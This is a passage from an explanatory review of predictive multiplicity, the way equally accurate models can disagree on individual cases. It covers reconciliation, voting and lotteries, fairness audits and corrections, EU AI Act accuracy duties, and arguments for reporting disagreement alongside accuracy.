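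Agreement on 50% also doesn't establish that the outcome is truly random. Roth and colleagues compare a world where it rains each day with a probability of one half and a world where God decided before the start of time which half of the days would be rainy. Nobody could use a record of dates and rainfall to tell these worlds apart. If another forecaster started predicting the rainy days better than chance, both parties would have to change the 50% model, but until then they would have no reason to.

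### Small groups, simple models and shared errors

A developer may not have enough data to improve a model's predictions, even where better ones are possible. Among 25 people who each have a 50% chance of repaying, the observed rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it often can't show which of two models, one predicting 40% and the other 60%, is closer. Reconciliation therefore leaves disagreements over small groups of people unresolved. Behzad and colleagues prove that it also protects a minority group for which one of the models is accurate. But the guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size, which is 97% of the population at the settings in their experiments.

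Roth and colleagues discuss a man named Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two models still disagree after reconciliation. They can't say what his true probability is, but because there are few people like him, an organisation can handle their cases separately. It could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

A second limit is the class of models that a developer is willing to use. The combination of two models usually lies outside their class, which is how Roth and colleagues reconcile their result with the multiplicity that Marx and colleagues measured among linear classifiers. A reconciled model is also harder to explain, because anyone using it must run both original models to see whether they disagree about a case and which corrections apply. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training a single interpretable model to copy the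 reconciled predictions, but this restricts the class of models again. No linear classifier can copy the majority vote of the four tied classifiers, so a developer who insists on a linear model still has to choose among equally good ones.

Reconciliation also misses errors that the models share. In the loan example, both models predict 70% for applicants with a job and savings, when the true rate is 90%. Since the models agree, reconciliation leaves these predictions unchanged, and they remain 20 points too low. Haghighat and colleagues try to correct such errors with a step called local patching, which compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar cases. On its own, this step lowered accuracy on all four datasets. They suggest this may be because they used only five similar cases for each prediction.

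They report that patching reduced the average absolute difference between predictions and the outcomes of similar cases by 6% to 14%. But that measure rewards overconfidence. In a group where 30% of people are positive, predicting 30% for everyone gives an average absolute error of 0.42, while predicting zero gives 0.30. On every dataset, majority voting, which rounds the models' answers, improved the measure more than patching did.

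### Choosing by a second criterion

When disagreement remains, a developer has to choose on some other basis. Black and colleagues recommend writing down that basis in advance as a "meta-rule". A lender's meta-rule might require accuracy above 95%, the use of only recent banking records, and nearly equal recall across demographic groups. The developer records the reason for each requirement and how much time and money were available for the search, so that a rejected applicant or a regulator can judge whether the choice was reasonable.

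Multiplicity is useful because a developer can often choose a fairer or simpler model without losing accuracy. In the United States, choosing a fairer model may also reduce legal risk. According to its official commentary, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits a lending practice that disproportionately harms a protected group if the lender could reasonably meet the same need by less harmful means. Black and colleagues argue that an equally accurate model with smaller disparities could count as a less harmful means.

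They warn against setting requirements for a model's inputs when the aim concerns its results. Two models can make identical predictions from entirely different features, so removing a controversial feature may change nothing for the people affected. A developer who wanted to preserve a disparity could search for a model that produces it from features that look harmless.

A second criterion rarely singles out one model. When Marx and colleagues looked for the smallest accuracy gap between racial groups, 102 models were nearly tied. Measurements of this gap also have sampling error, so picking the best of the 102 would depend partly on luck. More criteria would narrow the set further, but someone must still choose them, and that choice will favour some people over others.

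### Keeping predictions stable when a model changes

Developers replace models as new data arrive, and each replacement changes some predictions, which engineers call churn. Eaton and colleagues note that changes with no gain in accuracy can disrupt systems built around the earlier model. Even a slightly more accurate replacement can change far more predictions than its gain in accuracy requires. A developer with several equally good replacements can limit churn by choosing the one that agrees most with the model in use. Marx and colleagues search for the linear classifier that disagrees most with the baseline, and a developer could adapt their method to find the one that agrees most.

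Choosing a low-churn replacement, one that changes few of the old model's decisions, is a sensible way to limit disruption because it spares people reversals that no improvement in accuracy explains. But it also preserves whatever was arbitrary about the first model. If two equally good models would have treated an applicant differently, and the bank happened to adopt the one that refused the loan, a low-churn replacement will probably refuse it again, with no better reason than before.

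### Sending contested cases to people

An organisation can also have people decide the contested cases. Banerjee and colleagues score each case by how far the average probability from a pool of models is from 50%, minus how much the models' predictions change when the input changes slightly. Cases with low scores go to an expert. They tested this on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, using 100 copies of the language model BERT with error rates all within three percentage points of the best.

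When the researchers used a single model, about 40% of its errors escaped review, compared with about 25% for three models and about 15% for all 100. The full pool was wrong on roughly 17% of cases, so about 2.6% of all cases were wrong and unchecked. To achieve this, they let the share of cases sent to experts exceed the pool's error rate by up to 15 percentage points, so experts might have to review nearly a third of all cases.

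The calculation assumes that the experts are always right. If they were wrong on 10% of the cases they reviewed, they could add errors on another 3% of all cases, about as many as the system lets through. The assumption is fairly safe for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, because people supplied the correct answers. It is much weaker for predicting whether someone will repay a loan or be rearrested. If both outcomes are equally likely given the information the models used, an expert who sees only that information can't do better than chance. Review helps most when the expert can get new information, for instance by interviewing the applicant or ordering another medical test.

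### Voting and drawing lots

Black and colleagues describe three ways to make decisions when several models meet every requirement. A majority vote gives each person the answer that most of the models give. It suits a government agency, which has a duty to treat people consistently. Drawing a new model at random for each decision suits frequent, minor decisions, such as which advertisement to show. If 70% of the models predict that someone prefers credit card advertisements and 30% predict that they prefer car advertisements, the person sees both kinds in those proportions. Drawing one model at random and using it for everyone suits separate firms that hire or lend, because if they all used the same majority vote, an applicant refused by one would be refused by all.

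These methods differ in how much disagreement they leave. In the advertising example, a majority vote would differ from a randomly chosen model 30% of the time, and two random draws would differ from each other 42% of the time. Random draws can also lower accuracy. When Haghighat and colleagues drew one of their 25 models at random for each case, accuracy was 1% to 4% lower than when they averaged the models.

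Black and colleagues distinguish random choices from arbitrary ones. A developer who draws lots between tied models knows that they are tied and can explain why chance should decide, while one who deploys whichever model finished training first may not know that there was a choice. This distinction doesn't settle whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person refused, who gets the same answer either way.

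### When there are not enough places for everyone

Randomising over good models may still exclude the same people every time. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions where qualified candidates outnumber the places available. An employer can fill 10 jobs from 25 qualified applicants in over 3.2 million ways, all equally useful if only being qualified matters. The models in a Rashomon set may produce only a small and unrepresentative part of these allocations.

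They tested this with semi-synthetic hospital records closely modelled on real ones. In each simulation, a hospital chose patients for a care programme from a pool of 1,000, and patients qualified if they had a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers trained hundreds of models in each of four ways, for instance by resampling the training data, and kept those with nearly equal error. Each model filled the places with the patients it scored highest.

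When 32% of patients qualified and the programme had room for 25%, about 87% of the patients selected were qualified. With so few places, any single allocation with this success rate leaves out about 32% of the qualified patients. Depending on how the researchers varied the models, 15% to 30% of the qualified patients weren't selected by any model. Switching among hundreds of competing models therefore gave a chance to at most about half of the qualified patients whom one model would exclude, and to almost none with some ways of varying the models. Two allocations from the Rashomon set treated a patient alike about 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for two drawn from all equally useful allocations.

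The choice also affected fairness. In the least discriminatory allocation that any of the models produced, the selected Black patients had 1.1 to 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the selected white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. In other allocations with the same share of qualified patients, the ratio was below 0.9.

Jain and colleagues identified those other allocations with hindsight, knowing which patients turned out to qualify. A hospital doesn't know this when it fills the places. The finding is good evidence that the models systematically overlook some qualified patients, but it doesn't give the hospital a way to find them. Jain and colleagues accept that current information may not be enough and urge decision-makers to collect more.

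They also discuss lotteries weighted by predicted probability, which give lower-scoring candidates some chance of a place. If the predictions are informative, such a lottery will select fewer qualified people on average than taking the highest scores. When candidates are tied, it will select just as many on average. Suppose the bank in the earlier example can make only 200 loans. The 100 applicants with both a job and savings come first, which leaves 100 loans for the 200 applicants with only one of the two. Under the job model, all of these loans would go to people with jobs, and under the savings model, to people with savings. A lottery would give each of the 200 an even chance. In all three cases, the bank could expect about 50 of the 100 loans to be repaid.

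## What an audit based on confusion matrices misses

An organisation that has chosen one of several equally good models normally shows an auditor only that one. The auditor receives the model or its results on a test set, overall scores such as accuracy, precision and recall, and often a separate confusion matrix for each group, such as men and women. The group matrices can reveal discrimination that the overall scores hide, such as a model missing far more positive cases among women than among men. But they contain only counts, so they don't show which members of a group get wrong answers, or whether another equally good model would get different members wrong.

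### Equal error rates, unequal stability

Suppose a bank tests four loan-default models on 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants. In each group, 200 people will default. Every model has the confusion matrix from the first section in both groups, so it catches 150 of the defaulters, misses 50, and wrongly flags 50 of the 800 people who will repay. Among older applicants, all four models make their mistakes on the same 100 people. Among younger applicants, each model misses a different 50 defaulters and wrongly flags a different 50 people who will repay.

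| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of every model | 90% | 90% |
| Precision and recall of every model | 75% | 75% |
| Disagreement rate between any two models | 0% | 20% |
| Ambiguity | 0% | 40% |

An auditor who compares the confusion matrices for the two groups finds no gap, whichever model the bank submits. But equal error rates across groups don't determine how often two models are wrong about the same people. In this example, any two models share errors on 10% of the older applicants and none of the younger ones.

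It isn't obvious which group is worse off. Every model is wrong about the same 100 older applicants, while 400 younger applicants get a right or wrong answer depending on which model the bank chooses. A majority vote of the four models would be right about every younger applicant but still wrong about those 100 older ones, and the confusion matrices don't show this.

Real groups fall between these extremes. Predictions for a group with few members in the training data may be less stable, because a different sample would change more of what the model learns about that group. The group's error rate could still match that of a larger group whose outcomes are harder to predict. In the violent-rearrest data described earlier, the choice of model could change the prediction for about twice as large a share of African-Americans as of Caucasians.

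### Group gaps that depend on the model

The gap in error rates between groups can also differ greatly from one good model to another. In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) constructed a dataset with two groups and two classifiers that are both 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of the data. The first group's false-positive rate (the share of its negative cases that are wrongly flagged) is 32 percentage points higher than the second group's with one classifier and 25 points lower with the other. An auditor who saw only one classifier would find a serious disparity, and its direction would depend on which one the developer had submitted.

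A standard method for equalising the false-positive rates lowered accuracy on this dataset to 68%, because it changed the answers for many points that clearly belonged to one class. Ali and colleagues propose equalising errors only where good models disagree. For each decision, their method picks one of the good models at random, with probabilities that even out the groups' error rates among the disputed cases. Cases on which the models agree keep the same answer. In the example, using the first classifier for 44% of decisions and the second for 56% would make the overall gap zero on average and keep accuracy at 80%.

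The method treats errors shared by all the good models as unavoidable, which is right only if the model class is flexible enough for the task. In the bank example, it would ignore the 100 mistakes about older applicants, even if a missing feature or an overly simple model had caused them. It also makes some people's results depend on a random draw, so an auditor could see equal error rates on average without learning that chance had decided individual cases.

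### Fairness corrections that make predictions less stable

Developers often adjust a model, or how they train it, to reduce gaps between groups. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023), Long, Hsu and colleagues were the first to measure how such corrections affect the stability of individual predictions. They used two education datasets, one income dataset and three types of model: random forests, gradient boosting and logistic regression. For each type, they trained ten copies that differed only in the random seed, applied several published fairness corrections to every copy, and compared how much the copies disagreed before and after.

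One dataset held 50,000 records from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, which the models used to predict whether a student's humanities score would be high or low. Long and colleagues compared white and Asian students, as one group, with all other students. They measured unfairness as the average of the gaps between the two groups in recall and in false-positive rate. The corrections they examined most closely cut this average from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. An auditor with each group's confusion matrix would probably regard this as a success.

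In a student-performance task using random forests, copies of the model trained with different seeds mostly agreed before correction. Under two of the correction methods, the most stable half of the students' scores varied less across copies than before, but the other half varied much more. After correction, the predictions for about half of the students were consistent across seeds, but for 20% they were close to a coin flip.

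Part of this increase could be an artefact, because corrected models tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so a small change in a model can move a score a long way. To allow for this, Long and colleagues also converted the uncorrected models' scores to yes-or-no answers. They then set aside the students whose results barely varied either way. The largest remaining group had received the same answer from every uncorrected copy but varying scores after correction, so the correction had added instability. The typical standard deviation in this group was about 0.15, compared with about 0.5 when copies split evenly between yes and no, so for most of these students the copies were still far from an even split.

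Adding a fairness requirement can increase disagreement between equally good models, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that flags everyone whose value on one feature is above a cutoff. Without a fairness requirement, a single cutoff has the lowest error, and its average gap between groups is 0.15. If the gap may be no more than 0.1, that cutoff is ruled out, and two others, one on each side of it, tie for the lowest error among those still allowed. The developer must choose one, and that choice determines the outcome for everyone whose value lies between the two cutoffs.

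They also prove that perfect equality between groups does not limit ambiguity. For any permitted error rate, they can construct a dataset and a set of models that stay within that rate and have exactly equal accuracy across groups, yet conflict on every case. The construction resembles the sixteen models in an earlier section. If the permitted rate is 10%, eleven models are enough, each wrong about a different eleventh of each group. This is a worst case, though ten of the eleven models still agree about each person.

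The experiments are good evidence that some corrections reduce stability, but not that all do, since a third method produced copies that agreed on 90% of the students. When the researchers varied how strictly one method enforced equality between groups, stability changed little. The choice of method may therefore matter more than how strictly it enforces equality.

Long and colleagues' design probably also exaggerates the increase in instability, because the ten copies learned from the same training data. If the data had varied too, as in Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected copies would probably have been less stable. We can't tell from Long and colleagues' results how much instability a correction would have added in that case.

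Averaging corrected models restored most of the stability. On the ENEM data, averages of 30 corrected random forests varied no more than single uncorrected ones, and on the other education dataset averages of 17 were enough. The gap between groups remained small, at 0.06 or less. But Long and colleagues have not proved that an average of fair models is always fair, so a developer would need to measure the gap again after averaging.

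### Choosing the model and the test that look best

A developer can make group results look better without changing a single prediction. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, in *One Model Many Scores* (2024), demonstrated this with American census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. The task was to predict who had public health insurance. They combined nine design decisions, such as the type of model, which features to leave out and where to set the threshold, to get 61,440 designs. They then evaluated each resulting model in 28 ways, which differed in three respects:

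- whether they compared white people with everyone else as one group, or compared every racial group separately;
- whether they kept or left out certain small racial groups;
- which of seven test populations they used, such as everyone, only people in Los Angeles, or only US citizens.

The fairness score is the largest gap between any two groups in recall or in false-positive rate, whichever is greater, so 0 is perfectly equal and 1 is as unequal as possible. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 depending on how the model was evaluated. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when the researchers used the full test set and compared all the groups, and close to zero under other settings.

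Very small groups probably cause much of these swings. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, and a group with two or three positive cases in the test set can easily have a recall of 0% or 100%. A gap near 1 may therefore reflect a handful of people, which makes it weak evidence of discrimination. A gap near zero is also weak evidence of fairness if the developer merged several minorities to get it, because a high error rate in one can offset a low rate in another. An auditor can't detect either problem from a single published score.

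In a study by Simson and colleagues, most of the model designs had similar F1 scores, but their fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. The most influential decision was how to split the data into training and test sets, which accounted for about 38% of the variation in fairness scores. Few published evaluations would treat that as an important choice. The study examined only one prediction task, so the same decisions may matter less elsewhere.

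A developer can also benefit from luck. Suppose 100 equally accurate models all have a true gap of 5 percentage points between two groups, and the gaps measured on a test set have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that at least one model has a measured gap of less than 1 point is then about 88%. The developer can submit that model with a truthful confusion matrix for each group, but its gap on new data would probably be about 5 points. The effect would be smaller in practice, because models tested on the same cases share some sampling error.

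Some models really do have smaller gaps. An auditor can check whether an improvement is real by testing the chosen model on data the developer didn't use to choose it. It also helps to know how many models the developer tried.

### What an auditor would need

More detailed access allows an auditor to detect more of these problems:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
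|---|---|---|
| A confusion matrix for each group | Error rates by group, and the most that two models with that matrix could disagree | Results under other groupings, and actual disagreement |
| The prediction, true class and group for each test case | Scores under any grouping or subset of the test cases | Whether other good models would decide differently |
| Predictions from several competing models | Disagreement rate, ambiguity and conflict ratio for each group | Whether the developer held back models that disagree more |
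| The training data and code | Disagreement among models that the auditor trains, and how typical the submitted model is | Disagreement with kinds of model that the auditor doesn't train |

If the developer hands over the whole test set, an auditor can use the predictions for each case to detect the selective evaluation that Simson and colleagues describe. To detect the instability that Long and colleagues found, the auditor has to retrain the model and repeat the fairness correction each time, because the models may agree closely before correction.

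Retraining takes time and computing power, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their approach for large models. It may be practical for smaller ones. Simson and colleagues could identify the decisions that most influenced fairness from a random 1% of the designs, about 600 models, though they could not reliably rank the minor ones. They recommend that developers publish the full range of results with the final system, and suggest that people with a stake in the system could request such an analysis.

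### Accuracy for "specific persons" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on accuracy for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that these rules give providers a reason to report disagreement between models. Their argument draws on three articles and an annex:

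- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform "consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle.
- Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the documentation for the authorities must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" as well as the overall figure.
- Under Article 13, providers must also tell deployers, "when appropriate", how the system performs "regarding specific persons".

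Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that an overall score is not enough. They argue that if half of the equally accurate models would accept an applicant and half would reject them, none can make a reliable decision about that person. They recommend that providers give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for anyone the system assesses, which a provider could do by storing a small number of alternative models. Deployers would then involve a human in high-conflict cases.

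One objection is that both of their quotations from the Act omit the words after "specific persons". The full phrase in Article 13, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, is "specific persons or groups of persons". On one reading, a provider could comply by reporting separate confusion matrices for groups such as women, older people or patients at a particular hospital, without examining results for any individual.

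The Act's reference to persons would be redundant if only groups mattered, which supports Frohnapfel and colleagues' reading. But it is hard to say what a "degree of accuracy" for one person would be, since a single yes-or-no prediction is either right or wrong. The reference to persons may just mean particular kinds of people. Frohnapfel and colleagues concede that the Act has no criteria for choosing which individuals to assess, and that a provider may not know whom the system will be used on. Their summary says that the Act requires performance information for individuals, but their detailed analysis says only that the information "can include" it. They present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply, and accept that their advice to deployers goes beyond current duties.

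The word "consistently" in Article 15 refers to maintaining the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A bank that retrained its model every year and kept its accuracy at 90% could meet that requirement even if many applicants received a different answer each time.

A broader definition of accuracy helps their case more. When the European Commission asked standards bodies to write detailed rules, it defined accuracy as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with the share of correct predictions. Disagreement between models could therefore count as one measure of performance among several. Even if "specific persons" only means groups, a provider could report disagreement for each group alongside its error rates, which would reveal the difference between the older and younger applicants in the bank example. But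 the text doesn't clearly require providers to do this.

### When the rules apply

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

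The amendment still requires documentation to contain at least the elements in Annex IV, including those on accuracy for specific persons. Smaller companies can provide these elements on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. If the form requires only overall and group figures, many providers may never consider disagreement between models over individuals.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private bank's credit-scoring model that went on sale in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

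The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office powers to copy data and records, bring in independent experts, and order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. These powers could be enough to retrain a model and measure disagreement. But the AI Office mainly oversees systems built on general-purpose models from the same company or corporate group, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities will oversee most hospital risk scores and lending models.

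### The standard for classification tests

Technical standards may matter more in practice than the wording of the Act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for high-risk systems, and the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies with the requirements they cover. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that it is unclear how much these standards will cover individual performance.

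ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance*, is an international technical specification for testing classifiers. It is due to be replaced by a newer version, with further standards for other kinds of model. Frohnapfel and colleagues cite it as the existing standard for assessing classification, but they take their measures of disagreement from machine-learning research. The revision would be a natural place to define a measure of disagreement.

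A standard would have to specify which measure providers report and how they find the competing models, including the error tolerance and how the training data should vary. It would also have to require providers to state the class of models they searched. Otherwise they could choose a method that makes disagreement look small, just as Simson and colleagues' evaluation settings could make a group gap look small. An easy way would be to retrain every model on the same data.

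## The case for reporting disagreement with accuracy

Marx and colleagues argue that developers should measure and report predictive multiplicity in the same way as test error. The argument has five premises:

1. Accuracy, precision and recall don't determine what a model predicts for each case.
2. Some uses of a model depend on its predictions for individual cases.
3. Nobody can work out from the scores how much equally good models disagree.
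4. A developer can estimate the disagreement at an acceptable cost.
5. Knowing the estimate improves at least one decision.

If all five hold, developers should report disagreement for models whose individual predictions matter. The argument does not apply to other models.

### Do the scores leave individual predictions open?

Models with the same accuracy, or even the same confusion matrix, can disagree on individual cases, as the joint table in an earlier section showed. The tied linear classifiers in Marx and colleagues' 100-point dataset are an example. There is less room for disagreement when a model never makes one kind of error. A model with perfect recall flags every positive case, so another model with the same matrix must agree with it on all the positives and can differ only on the negatives. Two perfect models must agree on the whole test set, but they can still disagree on other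 data.

### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

A bank that uses a model to approve loans acts on individual predictions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman nonetheless doubt that a rejected applicant has a valid complaint merely because an equally good model would have approved the loan.

They first ask what "arbitrary" could mean. A model follows rules, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained. They argue that the most plausible meaning is that a decision fails to serve the lender's own aims. The applicant would then be complaining that the lender should have pursued its profits more efficiently, which a lender doesn't owe to applicants. Refusing someone because of race wrongs them, and breaking a promise about how the lender will decide may also wrong them, but arbitrariness isn't what makes either one wrong.

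Creel and Hellman worry that if most employers buy the same screening software, or train their own on the same data, a person the software misjudges may be rejected everywhere. They recommend picking a model at random from the good ones for each decision, so that the errors fall on different people.

Black and colleagues reply that a lender normally justifies a refusal by the accuracy of its model, and this justification fails for an applicant whom an equally accurate model would accept. They note that many legal scholars want protections inspired by due process, the right to a fair procedure, even where organisations use different algorithms. But they also cite the legal scholar Kim's point that nobody is entitled to have a developer choose one equally accurate model over another, which supports Creel and Hellman. An applicant could accept Kim's point and still want to know that the choice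 of model decided the outcome.

Creel and Hellman's argument is strongest where a rejected person can try elsewhere. Ganesh and colleagues point out that this is often possible in hiring, while law and medicine typically involve a single decision with no equivalent alternative. A defendant can't apply to another court for bail. The argument also depends on the lender having no duty to act in the applicant's interest. Doctors do have that duty to their patients, so it would be a poor answer to tell someone who had an unnecessary operation that the model served the hospital's aims.

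The harm of being refused everywhere is disputed too. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without work as separate algorithms would. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. A given candidate goes jobless in two of the six possible rankings with a shared algorithm and in 12 of the 36 pairs of rankings with separate ones, so the chance is one third either way. With a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by the other, because the first firm's runner-up is the top remaining candidate at the second.

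Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would succeed with varied algorithms if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but they object that this assumes there would be more jobs. The argument may fit loans better, since a bank can often lend to everyone who qualifies. In the bank example from the previous section, each of four models wrongly flagged a different 50 of the 800 younger applicants who would repay. If four banks all used the same model, 50 people who would repay could not borrow from any of them. If each bank used a different model, those 50 people could each borrow somewhere. But so could all 200 future defaulters, since each is missed by exactly one model.

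*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) adds that some people may deserve to be refused everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. It also gives a formal measure of how often different systems all fail the same person. Computing this measure requires individual predictions, so confusion matrices are still not enough on Creel and Hellman's view. Their view does change how to interpret disagreement. A bank may want its successive models to agree about an applicant, while a regulator worried about exclusion may want different banks' models to make their mistakes about different people.

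### What lay people find unfair

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, analysed answers from 358 adults in the United States, each of whom considered one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. Participants rated the system's fairness, then rated it again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts equally often but sometimes disagreed with the first.

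The overall rating barely changed. Participants became slightly less confident that the system's outcomes would be good or fair, and slightly more willing to say that using it was appropriate. Each shift was about 0.1 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

Participants cared much more about what should happen when the models disagreed. When given pairs of options, they chose a human expert about 80% of the time that option was available. They chose a random decision, which Creel and Hellman recommend, only 28% of the time, and they also tended to reject the usual practice of using the original model. The survey doesn't test Creel and Hellman's main claim, because its questions were about one system at a time and not about being refused everywhere.

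The unchanged ratings are weak evidence that multiplicity is harmless. The situations were hypothetical, and no participant learned that a decision about them personally depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower the ratings. They recommend that model documentation report the share of test cases that could receive a conflicting prediction, and suggest that public statements about a model could include it too.

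### When people make the final decision

When a person sees a model's prediction and then decides, the choice of model matters less if the particular score doesn't sway them. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a selective American university in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They built two similarly accurate models from the same features but slightly different historical data. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

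Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable of their two scores, even when the scores were far apart. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never accepted or rejected anyone automatically because of a score. The result may not hold in other settings. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of felony sentencing in Virginia, in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences.

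At the other extreme, some systems act on predictions directly, such as those that remove posts from a social network. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) warns that if nobody can tell correct decisions from wrong or arbitrary ones, a platform may remove too much or too little content without anyone noticing. A developer therefore can't tell from the model alone whether a use depends on individual predictions, because that depends partly on the organisation.

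### Can the scores show how much models disagree?

Accuracy does limit discrepancy, which can be at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. Suppose a hospital would act only on a discrepancy above 5%, and the tolerance is half a percentage point. If the baseline's error rate is below 2.25%, the discrepancy must be below 5%, and the hospital doesn't need to train more models to check it.

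The limit is much less useful for weaker models. In Marx and colleagues' eight recidivism datasets, the baselines' training errors ranged from 31.0% to 37.7%. With a tolerance of one point, the limit on discrepancy was therefore between 63% and 76%, which excludes almost nothing of practical interest. The share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. Some of that spread may come from searches that ran out of time, but it would be hard to predict from error rates this similar.

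A baseline model can pass the hospital's test and still disagree a lot with a competing model. This can happen when positives are rare, because the two models may flag entirely different people, or when a small group has a much higher error rate.

Accuracy limits delta-ambiguity, but the limit is useful only when the models are accurate. If no competing model errs on more than 2.75% of cases, fewer than about 9% of cases can have a conflict ratio above 0.3. If the models err on a third of cases, the same calculation gives no limit.

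### Is the estimate affordable and well defined?

Measuring disagreement between small models takes a modest amount of compute, because Frohnapfel and colleagues got good estimates from a few hundred varied models. If each model takes a minute to train, 200 models take a little over three hours. With 200 models, a conflict ratio near 0.3 has a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with ten points for a pool of 20.

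Developers may have to train more models than they keep, because only models that score well enough count. If one in ten qualifies, a developer needs to train 2,000 to keep 200. In some of their tests, Frohnapfel and colleagues chose each tolerance so that at least 200 of 2,000 models qualified. This gave them pools of equal size, but the definition of "equally good" then varied across datasets and model types.

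A more basic objection is that disagreement depends not only on the model but also on the tolerance and the class of models that the developer considers. Changing the class can turn total ambiguity into none, as in the 100-point dataset. Accuracy also depends on choices, such as the threshold and the test set, but once those are fixed, it describes one model. A disagreement figure still depends on which other models the developer looked for, so two companies' figures are comparable only if both followed the same procedure. This is a good reason to publish the procedure with the figure and not to rank products by disagreement.

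Most organisations cannot retrain very large models hundreds of times. Ganesh and colleagues describe two methods that need less computation. One uses the shape of the error surface around the trained model to estimate which predictions could easily change. The other leaves dropout switched on while the model makes predictions. Both cover only variations close to one trained model, so they may miss a competing model that works quite differently.

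A developer can also retrain only the last layer, as in the medical imaging experiment described earlier, or compare the model with existing ones that score about as well, as Yang and Wang did with language models. The second method requires only running the models. Neither method shows what would happen if the developer retrained the large model from scratch, so developers of the largest models can afford to demonstrate some disagreement but not to estimate all of it.

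### Would anyone decide better?

Marx and colleagues mention several decisions that reporting disagreement could change. A developer might choose a different model, give people with conflicting predictions the favourable answer, or not deploy a model at all. Reporting disagreement might also affect how a bank explains its loan refusals. If a competing model would have approved the loan, it would support a contradictory explanation, so the bank shouldn't present its own model's reasons as the only interpretation of the data.

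There is some indirect evidence that reporting disagreement helps. Cooper and colleagues found far more errors on cases where retrained models often disagreed, so sending those cases to a well-informed reviewer could prevent many mistakes. There is less direct evidence. Lee and colleagues varied which score officers saw but didn't tell them where the models disagreed, and Meyer and colleagues asked for opinions about hypothetical systems. Neither study measured whether people make better decisions when they receive a disagreement figure.

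Readers could also mistake disagreement for error, or agreement for correctness. In the earlier ten-case example, model M5 is right about all four highly contested cases and wrong about two of the other six.

A developer can guard against both misreadings by publishing the deployed model's error rate separately for contested and uncontested cases. For M5, the rate would be 0% on contested cases and 33% on uncontested ones.

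### Does calibrated uncertainty already suffice?

A further objection, which is often right, is that a model with calibrated probabilities already identifies the doubtful cases. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are sufficient when the difficulty comes from noise in the data, and that they usually take less computation. In the Catalan prison study, the models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were near the threshold, so the scores alone would have identified many of the disputed cases.

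But calibration doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier loan example, one calibrated model gave an applicant with a job and no savings a 70% chance of repayment, and another gave the same applicant 30%. An officer who saw only the 70% wouldn't know that an equally accurate, equally calibrated model recommended refusal. Reconciling the two models would remove the conflict, but somebody would have to notice it first. Frohnapfel and colleagues add that disagreement between calibrated models may matter most when the people a model is used on differ from those in its training data.

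A developer can check whether calibrated probabilities are enough by looking at the contested cases. If nearly all of them have probabilities close to the decision threshold, the developer can identify most of them from the probabilities alone. If many have confident predictions, a disagreement report would reveal conflicts that the probabilities don't show.

### Uses that don't need it

Some uses depend only on totals. Suppose a researcher uses a classifier to estimate what share of news reports criticise the government. If π is the true share, the classifier will flag, on average,

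(1 − specificity) + π × (recall + specificity − 1).

The 1,000-case model has a recall of 75% and a specificity of 93.75%, so the share of reports it is expected to flag is 6.25% + 0.6875π, where π is the true share of positive reports. If it flags 20% of the reports, the estimated true share is also 20%. Any other model with the same recall and specificity would give the same estimate on average, whichever reports it got wrong.

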